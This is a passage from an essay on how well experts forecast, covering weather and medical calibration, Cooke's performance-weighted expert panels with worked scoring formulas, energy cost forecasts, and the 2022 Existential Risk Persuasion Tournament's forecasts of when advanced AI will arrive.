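The project also combined individual forecasts by formula. Its best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, as Cooke's panels do, counted recent forecasts more heavily than old ones, and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. One common way of making that final push is

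adjusted probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the group's average and a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If each of them reaches 70% from a separate clue, someone who had all the clues would be more confident than any of them. It makes less sense for forecasters who have all read the same reports, as people who follow AI often have. Mellers and colleagues credit the formulas with part of their success but give no separate figure for the weighting, so their results can't show how much it added.

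Better methods can still produce worse forecasts on a single question. In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. These scores correspond to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%.

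### Rain and pneumonia

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts nationwide since 1965. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* calls the field unique because researchers have evaluated so many of its forecasts in detail. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained almost 90% of the time, according to a passage from the book *Risk Intelligence* in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*.

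*Overconfidence*, by Plous, plots these forecasts on the same chart as doctors' estimates of whether their patients had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, but the doctors were far too sure that their patients were ill. The medical data come from *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's 1981 study of doctors at an outpatient clinic.

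Later writers disagree about how large the doctors' error was. The passage from *Risk Intelligence* says that about 15% of patients had pneumonia when doctors put the chance at 90%. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* says that 20% did when doctors were 88% confident. Both figures show severe overconfidence. A forecaster who gives an 88% chance to events that happen 20% of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.62, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

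The doctors could still tell which patients were more likely to have pneumonia, but their probabilities were too high. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found that the doctors responded sensibly to how informative each symptom's presence or absence was, and appeared to take proper account of how common pneumonia was. Fear of missing a case may have raised their estimates, since sending a sick patient home is worse than ordering a needless X-ray. Someone with the clinic's records could correct for this by treating the doctors' 88% as 20%, but no such records exist for forecasts of general AI.

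A companion study, Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski's *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, helps to explain why experience hadn't corrected the doctors. It found that doctors relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't X-ray every patient who had it. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 people with coughs. Of the 200 with a fever, 30 have pneumonia, and so do 30 of the 800 without one. If the doctor X-rays only the feverish patients, he or she will find only the 30 cases with a fever. The doctor will conclude that pneumonia nearly always comes with fever, and each new case will seem to confirm this, although half of all cases have no fever.

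### When experience produces skill

Daniel Kahneman made his name by documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein by studying experts such as fire commanders whose instincts were excellent. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Skilled intuition, in their view, needs two things:

- an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen;
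- a chance to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Rain forecasting meets both conditions. The atmosphere follows stable physical laws, and a forecaster who makes one prediction a day learns within a day whether it was right. Statistical guidance also helps, so forecasters' accuracy doesn't come from practice alone. They are less successful with hail than with rain.

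Kahneman and Klein consider medicine a fairly regular environment, so the pneumonia doctors probably struggled because of poor feedback. They argue that long-term political forecasting fails instead because history depends on too many accidents, and ask readers to imagine the 20th century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. They call predicting such developments "simply impossible".

Long-term politics probably does contain some usable cues, since otherwise foxes would not have beaten hedgehogs. According to CXO Advisory's summary, people who did better on Tetlock's short-term questions also did better on the long-term ones, which would be odd if the long-term results were pure luck. Forecasters in the later tournament showed real skill over a few months. The evidence suggests that the cues weaken as the horizon lengthens, and that experts struggle to recognize the limits of their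 knowledge.

Plous describes an experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists and students read a man's life story in four parts and answered the same questions about him after each part. After the first part, they answered 26% of the questions correctly and were 33% confident on average. They grew more confident with each later part, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. People with access to an AI company's internal plans have far better information than Oskamp's readers did, but the experiment is a reason not to treat their greater confidence as proof of greater accuracy.

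Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often skilled at some of their tasks but not others. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Likewise, an AI researcher may be excellent at predicting which experiment will work next month but have no special insight into when general AI will arrive.

Interviews can be very good at uncovering skills people learn through practice. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who noticed dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests showed them, but who couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies, step by step, and compiled a list of signs from their answers. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became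 the basis of a training programme. A questionnaire with fixed questions could not have found signs that its designers didn't know about. The interviews worked because the nurses had seen many sick babies and learned what happened to each one.

### Energy costs that fell faster than experts expected

Forecasts of energy costs are a closer comparison with AI because they concern a technology that improves with investment. In a structured elicitation of these costs, the organisers typically ask specialists for low, middle and high estimates of what a technology will cost in a future year.

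Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, checked such forecasts against actual costs in 2019 for six technologies. They also tested two simple models, using only data from before each forecast. One model assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage every year. The other, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a constant percentage r each time total production doubles:

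cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

Compared with the experts, the models gave ranges that contained the actual cost much more often and middle estimates that were closer to it. But both underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector.

Wright's law shows how that can happen even to someone who understands the technology perfectly. Suppose a device becomes 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. A forecaster who expects three doublings predicts a cost of 51% of today's. If subsidies bring about five doublings in the same period, the cost falls to 33%. The forecast was too high only because the forecaster underestimated how much people would build. Forecasts of AI also depend on how much companies will spend on computing power.

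Experts on wind power made a similar mistake. In a 2015 survey, 163 of them expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. They saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by 2030. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs by 2050* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports a second survey, of 140 experts in 2020. By then, costs had fallen far more than the 2015 group had predicted, and the new cost estimates for 2050 were about half the old ones.

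The 2020 group expected costs to fall a further 37% to 49% by 2050, about the same percentage drop as the 2015 group had expected from a higher starting cost. Alexander suspected that AI researchers, out of habit, give the same number of years whenever they are asked. The wind experts may have given a percentage out of habit too, but they may also have been right to expect a similar drop again, since a technology can keep improving at a steady rate.

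The energy results weaken the case that better-run surveys would fix forecasts of general AI. Energy experts could see new prices every year and answered precise questions, but most of them still erred in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove a shared error. The results amount to fewer than six independent tests, however, because the same policies helped several of the technologies at once.

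Experts don't always underestimate change. Tetlock's political experts overestimated it. In 2016, AI researchers were roughly right about how many tasks AI would be able to do, but in 2022 they expected much slower progress than occurred. So it would be rash to correct a forecast of general AI based on the usual direction of error in another field.

### How forecasting general AI compares

| What experts forecast | Wait for the answer | Similar cases to learn from | How they did |
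|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | About a day | Hundreds a year | Almost perfectly calibrated |
| Pneumonia | Days, but only for some patients | Many, selectively checked | Far too confident |
| World events in the tournament | About three months | Dozens a year | Well calibrated, and better with training and teams |
| Politics in Tetlock's study | Often years | Few | Barely better than guessing |
| Energy costs | Years | A few technologies | Too slow in almost every case |
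| Arrival of general AI | Years or decades | None | Unknown |

General AI has the worst conditions in the table, because it will arrive only once and people may not agree on when it has. The tournament's questions stayed open for at most 418 days, while the median wait forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was 24 years, about 21 times as long. Success at forecasting three months ahead is weak evidence for the accuracy of a forecast 24 years ahead, and superforecasters have since made large errors about AI over much shorter periods.

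The conditions for learning to forecast are better for the intermediate steps towards general AI. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores every few months gets clear answers quickly and can learn from them, as the tournament's volunteers did. This fits the record of company leaders, whose forecasts were most accurate for products and coding a few months ahead. It also suggests asking experts about work in which they have had practice with feedback. An interviewer who asks an engineer why recent training runs succeeded or failed draws on such practice, as the researchers did with the nurses, but the engineer has had none in predicting when general AI will arrive.

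Incentives also differ. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of accuracy, but it showed them their own Brier scores and published the best scores on a leader board, so they gained status by being right. Experts who talk to reporters about general AI gain status by being quoted, which rewards bold predictions about timing long before anyone can check them. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey get no publicity, which removes most of that reward, but they are not rewarded for accuracy either.

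## Performance-weighted panels: Cooke's classical model and its record

The Good Judgment Project needed a year to find its superforecasters. Most organisations that consult experts can't wait that long, and the events they ask about may be decades away. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a method that avoids this wait by asking seed and target questions in the same exercise and weighting the experts by their seed answers. He called it the classical model because it resembles classical statistical tests.

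*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels that used the classical model for paying clients. The 521 experts worked in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanoes, food poisoning and banking. Most panels took one to three months of staff time.

### From ten answers to a weight

For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many seed questions, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions.

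The calibration score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the expert's probabilities were right. It starts with the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05):

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

N is the number of seed questions. The part in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Empty intervals add nothing to it. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seed questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that this distribution produces a value at least as large as D. A score near zero means a well-calibrated expert would hardly ever get counts this far from those expected.

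Here are two invented experts who answered ten seed questions.

| | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Greg | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Greg's ranges should have contained the true value about nine times in ten, but they missed it six times. Fiona's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a question in each of the outer intervals.

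Small differences between good calibration scores mean little. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) write that a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. An expert who scores 0.8 may therefore be no better calibrated than one who scores 0.4, though the method gives the first twice the weight if their ranges are equally narrow. A score of 0.002 is much harder to attribute to chance.

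Calibration alone would reward experts for giving enormous ranges, so the method also scores information. For each question, the organisers take the smallest range that contains every expert's values, and the true answer if they know it, and extend it at both ends, usually by 10%. They then compare the expert's probabilities with an even spread over this background range:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

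Each r is the share of the background range that the interval covers. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the organisers use a logarithmic scale. The expert's information score is the average over the seed questions. It doesn't depend on the true answers, so an expert can raise it by giving narrower ranges.

The weight is the product of the two scores, unless the calibration score is below a cut-off:

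weight = calibration × information, or zero below the cut-off

The organisers scale the weights to add up to 1. To set the cut-off, they usually start with everyone and drop experts one at a time, lowest calibration score first. They keep the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information scores on the seed questions. Calibration matters far more than information, because calibration scores on one panel can differ by a factor of millions, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three or four.

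Suppose Fiona and Greg now forecast how many days a flooded road will stay closed. Fiona's three values are 10, 30 and 60, and Greg's are 90, 100 and 110, so the background range runs from 0 to 120 days. Fiona's information score on this question is 0.57 and Greg's is 1.36. If these scores are typical of their seed answers, their weights before scaling are 0.47 and 0.0024. Greg's ranges are much narrower, but he gets about 0.5% of the total weight.

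| Forecast of days closed | 5% value | 50% value | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Greg | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| Equal weights | 12 | 72 | 109 |
| Performance weights | 10 | 30 | 66 |
| Average of the two experts' values | 50 | 65 | 85 |

Any cut-off above 0.002 would remove Greg and leave only Fiona's forecast. The equal-weight forecast's middle value of 72 days is strange, since neither expert thinks it at all likely, but the forecast's wide range correctly reflects how much they disagree.

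In the last row, the organisers have averaged the experts' values instead of their probabilities. The resulting range of 35 days is narrower than Fiona's own, even though the two experts contradict each other. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake". (The AI Impacts surveys avoid it by averaging probabilities.)

### Twenty experts on melting ice

In 2018 Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used the method to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level, and published the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Computer models of ice sheets had large gaps, and satellites had observed the ice for only about 25 years.

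The team invited 31 researchers with recent publications on the subject. Twenty-two attended, 13 at a workshop in Washington and nine at one near London. Two participants misunderstood what they were estimating, so the team left out their answers. Meeting for two days with prepared questions helped the team discover these misunderstandings but didn't prevent them.

The remaining 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. The briefing included a sample question from an earlier panel about how much ice Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. For the target questions, the experts estimated how much snow each ice sheet would gain, how much meltwater would run off and how much ice would flow into the sea. The estimates covered warming of 2 °C and 5 °C, and four dates from 2050 to 2300. The experts also judged whether an extreme result for one process would make an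 extreme result for another more likely.

Calibration scores ranged from about one in 70 million to 0.52, and only eight experts scored above 0.01. The usual procedure would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and kept two of them, but Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 to represent more of the field. The top two still received 58% of the weight.

The choice of method substantially changed the forecast. The table gives the mean rise by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, excluding about 8 cm from ice loss already under way.

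| Experts included | Weights | Mean rise |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Equal | 86 cm |
| The eight above 0.01 | Equal | 63 cm |
| The eight above 0.01 | By performance | 59 cm |
| The top two | By performance | 56 cm |

Almost all of the change came from dropping the 12 lowest-scoring experts. Whether the other eight had equal weights hardly mattered. In an earlier trial with nine experts, weighting had shifted the estimate in the same direction. With 3 °C of warming, the mean projected rise by 2100 fell from 62 cm to 34 cm when the weighting kept only two of the nine.

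The published forecast used the eight weighted experts and included the 8 cm. With 5 °C of warming, it gave a median rise of 51 cm by 2100 and a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. With 2 °C, the figures were 26 cm and 81 cm.

On the seed questions, the weighted forecast had a calibration score of 0.63, compared with 0.13 for equal weights, and it was also more informative. But the same questions had been used to set the weights. Nobody will know before 2100 whether it was right to ignore the 12 experts, and planners have to decide the height of sea walls before then.

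### Testing the weights on new questions

Cooke and Goossens say that no theorem guarantees that performance weights will beat equal weights, so the case for using them has to be empirical. Equal weights had the best score in only one of their 45 panels. Performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 panels. In another 15, the procedure gave one expert all the weight, so the panel's forecast was that expert's.

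These results prove little because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. A procedure that searches for the best-scoring combination will nearly always find one that scores well on those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that the measure of success, calibration multiplied by information, was also used to calculate the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method.

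Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) replied that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. According to Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights won in nine of the 14 panels Clemen tried. If each method were equally likely to win a panel, performance weights would win nine or more of 14 about one time in five. Lin and Cheng repeated the test with more panels and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 panels, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

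Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and get equal weights, so the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert appears four times as good, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. That forecast is then tested on the removed toss, which was a tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about 100 times less likely to be right than the original 50% forecast.

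The test is biased against performance weights, but the example doesn't show that they are better than a simple average. If the coin is fair, both experts are equally wrong and their simple average is exactly right, so performance weights should do worse, though by less than the test shows.

A better test holds back several questions at once. In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them. Ten seed questions can be split in 1,022 ways. Performance weights did significantly better overall. Colson and Cooke report that the true answer was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions repeatedly reuse the same few hundred true answers, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions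 would be. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents the study's results as needing no explanation. Colson and Cooke mention that a later check of the code found errors affecting a few cases, which they corrected.

Colson and Cooke applied the corrected code to 33 newer panels. They used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 panels with 530 experts.

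| Test | Panels | Questions used for testing | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | 45 | The ones that set the weights | 44 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | The ones that set the weights | 32 |
| Clemen | 14 | One left out at a time | 9 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | The remaining 20% | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including the 33 | The remaining 20% | 42 |

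If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result as lopsided as 26 out of 33 would be about one in a thousand, and for 42 out of 49 it would be about one in five million. Most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and his collaborators, while outsiders such as Clemen found a weaker advantage. But Cooke has made the data public, and holding back several questions is a better method than Clemen's. Performance weights usually win on questions from the same field that experts answer in the same session.

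Performance weights don't always outperform equal weights. In the San Diego panel, which had eight experts and ten seeds, they scored much better than equal weights on the full set of seeds. But they scored worse on held-back questions, whatever share of the seeds Colson and Cooke used to set the weights. A good score on the full set is only a moderate guide to how the weights will do on new questions, so someone who commissions a single panel can't be sure of avoiding such a case.

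### Whether the best experts were lucky

Performance weights can help only if some experts are consistently better than others. If the differences in their scores came from tiredness, distraction or a lucky choice of questions, the expert who scored best on the seed questions would be no better than anyone else on the target questions.

Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling the answers in each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. Each time, they created imaginary experts by dealing out the real experts' answers at random, question by question, so one imaginary expert might get the first answer from Fiona and the second from Greg. They then compared the scores of the real and scrambled panels. If real experts differ only by luck, those scores should look alike.

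In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Chance alone would produce that result in two or three panels, and the probability of getting it in 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. So the same experts tended to do well, or badly, across questions. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the panels the experts may not really have differed, in which case equal weights would have been just as good.

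Scrambling reproduced the best scores in the real panels more easily than the worst ones. This fits the ice-sheet study, where dropping weak experts mattered more than ranking the strong ones. A bad record would be more consistent because somebody who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow will miss the truth on almost any subject, while somebody with one or two misses may be skilled or just lucky.

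In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), Bolger and Rowe argued that unequal weighting of any kind is unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. The scrambling test removes much of the worry about reliability, since a purely random measure could not have produced those results. It doesn't show whether the scores are valid, because a panel's seed questions may call for different knowledge than its target questions, and scrambling the seed answers can't detect that.

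The classical model measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, not their expertise in the usual sense. Cooke and Goossens advise organisers to tell modest experts that those with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes not the best at judging uncertainty. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons".

Clemen also asked whether experts get the best result by answering each question honestly. They do with the Brier score, but the classical model guarantees it only in the long run, over many questions. An expert who knows the answers to all ten seed questions and gives ranges that contain them, with five answers above the middle value and five below, would get a calibration score of 0.55. By deliberately putting one range too high and another too low, the same expert would match Fiona's counts and score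 0.83. This trick is hard to use in practice because nobody knows all the answers, but it shows that ten questions are too few for the guarantee to hold.

Colson and Cooke reply that adding up separate scores for each question has its own weakness. Someone who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time, so the total doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong. This is true of a single forecaster's score, but weighting depends on comparing forecasters. If the coin landed heads every time, someone who said 95% would score far better than someone who said 50%.

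### Finding good seed questions

A good seed question tests the judgment that the target question needs. Cooke and Goossens note that performance on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field, so organisers can't use a standard quiz. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one that nobody can answer yet but whose answer will become known later. Experts have to forecast that answer, as they do for the target question.

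An investment firm forecasting rents for its own buildings came close to this ideal. Five of its staff first forecast published rent indices for large Dutch cities. A year later, researchers could compare the forecasts for the firm's buildings with the actual rents, which is rarely possible with target questions. The performance-weighted forecast was much better calibrated than the equal-weighted one, but the equal-weighted medians were slightly closer to the true values, because the method rewards well-calibrated ranges and doesn't directly reward accurate medians.

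A panel on space debris shows how the choice of seed questions can go wrong. The experts were asked how many pieces of debris had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. They didn't know the yearly figures and assumed that the number had grown steadily, when it had varied at random. Cooke and Goossens conclude that the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply. Their scores were therefore a poor guide to how well they could forecast debris over the following ten years.

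Seed questions can also be too similar. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because one surprise affects several questions. Suppose four of an expert's ten questions concern rents in one city, and an unexpected slump pushes all four below the 5% values. Even if the other six answers fall evenly on either side of the median, the expert's calibration score drops to 0.008, below the ice-sheet team's cut-off, although the expert misjudged only one thing. The same problem arose with the AI researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks, many of which depended on the same advances.

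More seed questions would help, but experts get tired. Cooke and Goossens say fatigue sets in after two hours and advise against sessions longer than half a day. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten. Of the 33 panels that Colson and Cooke studied, 21 had ten or fewer.

The ice-sheet panel had 16 seed questions, and its weights could still be unstable. Bamber and colleagues found that removing any single question changed the combined forecast only slightly. Cooke and colleagues removed three at a time and chose the best cut-off for each of the 560 resulting versions, instead of fixing it at 0.01. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%. The looser cut-off of 0.01 was therefore a sensible choice.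 It barely lowered the panel's score on the seed questions, and it kept three of those questions from determining which one expert received all the weight.

### How much does weighting add?

The main benefit of performance weights on held-back questions is narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke found that performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as equal-weighted ones when at least half of the seed questions were used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues say this corresponds to ranges roughly half as long. Calibration gets slightly worse. Across the 49 panels, the average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster averages 0.5, so neither score is concerning, though a test with two or three questions can't detect much.

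When the score is calibration multiplied by information, performance weights have a typical advantage of 1.63 to 1. The advantage is about 2.0 when one expert gets all the weight and 1.4 when several share it. It is only 1.2 when even the best expert has a calibration score below 0.5.

These ratios describe the quality of whole ranges, and the gain is smaller for someone who wants a single number. Cooke and colleagues used the average of the experts' medians as a baseline because it is what people usually calculate. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times those of the equal-weighted one. They call these improvements of 65% and 46%, but the two forecasts reduced the baseline's error by 39% and 32%.

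Most of the gain comes from asking experts for ranges and averaging the probabilities. Performance weights remove only about 12% of the remaining error, and that figure is probably too high because the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

One of the questions shows why averaging medians works badly. A panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high answers pulled it up. Combining the experts' full ranges gave medians close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance.

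None of these studies measures the gain over informal consultation. To do that, researchers would have to interview some experts informally, put similar experts through a structured panel, and score both groups against the truth. In the classical-model studies, the experts were trained, given carefully worded questions and asked for ranges, whether their judgments were then weighted equally or by performance. Comparing the two weightings therefore doesn't show how much those steps contributed.

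The best indirect evidence comes from comparing individual experts with panels. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, meaning their stated ranges fitted the facts badly. Equal-weighted forecasts scored that low in only one of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels. A reporter who quotes one expert at random will therefore usually get unreliable ranges. The plain average of a dozen such experts is normally well calibrated. Averaging appears to fix most of the calibration problem, and performance weighting then mainly makes the forecast more precise.

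A good panel also keeps some strengths of an interview. After a group meeting, analysts typically question each expert separately and record the reasons for every answer. Cooke and colleagues value these conversations because analysts can explore an expert's reasoning, and advise against sending a questionnaire to a large group and hoping enough people reply. Cooke and Goossens call a study that only maps a community's views a "census", a term that fairly describes the AI Impacts surveys.

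## The 2022 tournament of domain experts and superforecasters

Cooke's panels consist of specialists who typically spend a day or two on their answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), specialists spent four months debating with superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project had picked for their accuracy. The tournament covered threats that could kill a large part of humanity or all of it, and some of its questions concerned general AI. It produced long-range forecasts, but some questions had answers within three years, which allowed an early test of the forecasters' accuracy.

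The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Some of the organisers' posts swap these two numbers.) Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. The experts had all volunteered, so, like the people reporters quote, they were not a random sample of their fields. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and 42% of the experts had been to one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

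### From private forecasts to team debate

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's format. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined an online group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate, after which everyone submitted new individual forecasts. There were 59 questions, which the organisers later counted as 172, presumably because many had several parts.

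The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate long-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they instead offered participants money for persuasive arguments, for correct forecasts of intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say.

Under what the organisers call reciprocal scoring, forecasters are scored on how well they predict other people's answers. The rationale is that careful forecasters will mostly reach the conclusions the evidence supports, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth. In an earlier randomised experiment, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as Brier scoring did. But if all the careful forecasters share a mistake, reciprocal scoring also rewards people for making it.

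Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the debate covered too many questions. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more, but he wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI. He also "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

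The teams wrote down their reasons, which a survey median leaves out. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar lists the main ones. People who expected general AI soon pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement that comes from training bigger models on more data. People who expected it late thought that it needed new breakthroughs or that training data would run out, and they noted how badly earlier AI forecasts had done. At least one team considered that we might live in a simulation in which nobody can build general AI.

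### 2060 for a modest target

Participants forecast when the first "advanced AI" would be publicly known. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, and solve the kind of programming problems employers set in interviews. It also had to learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Participants also forecast whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The table gives each group's median answers.

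| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, 50% date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People who gave a date | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People who forecast Bostrom's verdict | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

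The superforecasters' date of 2060 is remarkably late for what the question required. The AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey that summer gave the same date for HLMI, which is much harder to achieve. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus forecasts were 2028 for a looser set of conditions and 2040 for a stricter one. AI now proves new theorems and writes much of Anthropic's code, so it has surely met the conditions about questions and programming already, which leaves the Turing test and the video game.

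The contrast between 1% and 9% for 2030 is much less reliable than it looks, because only five AI experts answered and their median is a single person's forecast. The larger group of experts from all fields gave 3%.

Debate also affected the two groups differently. Hadshar reports that during the tournament, the spread of dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% among the superforecasters and grew by 35% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' growing agreement is weak evidence for 2060, since Delphi panels can also converge on a wrong answer.

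The organisers ran a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which produced much lower forecasts. It offered no reward for accuracy and defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and the median AI expert 20%. Linear interpolation between the groups' 2050 and 2100 forecasts of Bostrom's verdict gives about 42% for superforecasters and 62% for experts by 2070. Perhaps respondents expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard, or perhaps the new wording simply prompted different numbers, as wording seems to have done in the AI Impacts surveys.

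Some median forecasts in the follow-up were inconsistent. The AI experts' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 15% by 2070 but 5% by 2100, although any such year before 2070 is also before 2100. Twenty-three AI experts answered each question. If they were the same people, some of them must have given inconsistent answers, because the medians would otherwise have been consistent. The superforecasters' medians had a smaller inconsistency of the same kind, at 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

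### Why Bostrom decides

A forecasting question needs an outcome that somebody can declare, which is why a question might ask about one man's opinion, even though this seems a strange way to measure technology. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the subject has slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The list of tests for advanced AI is such a proxy, and a very capable system could fail to count because nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

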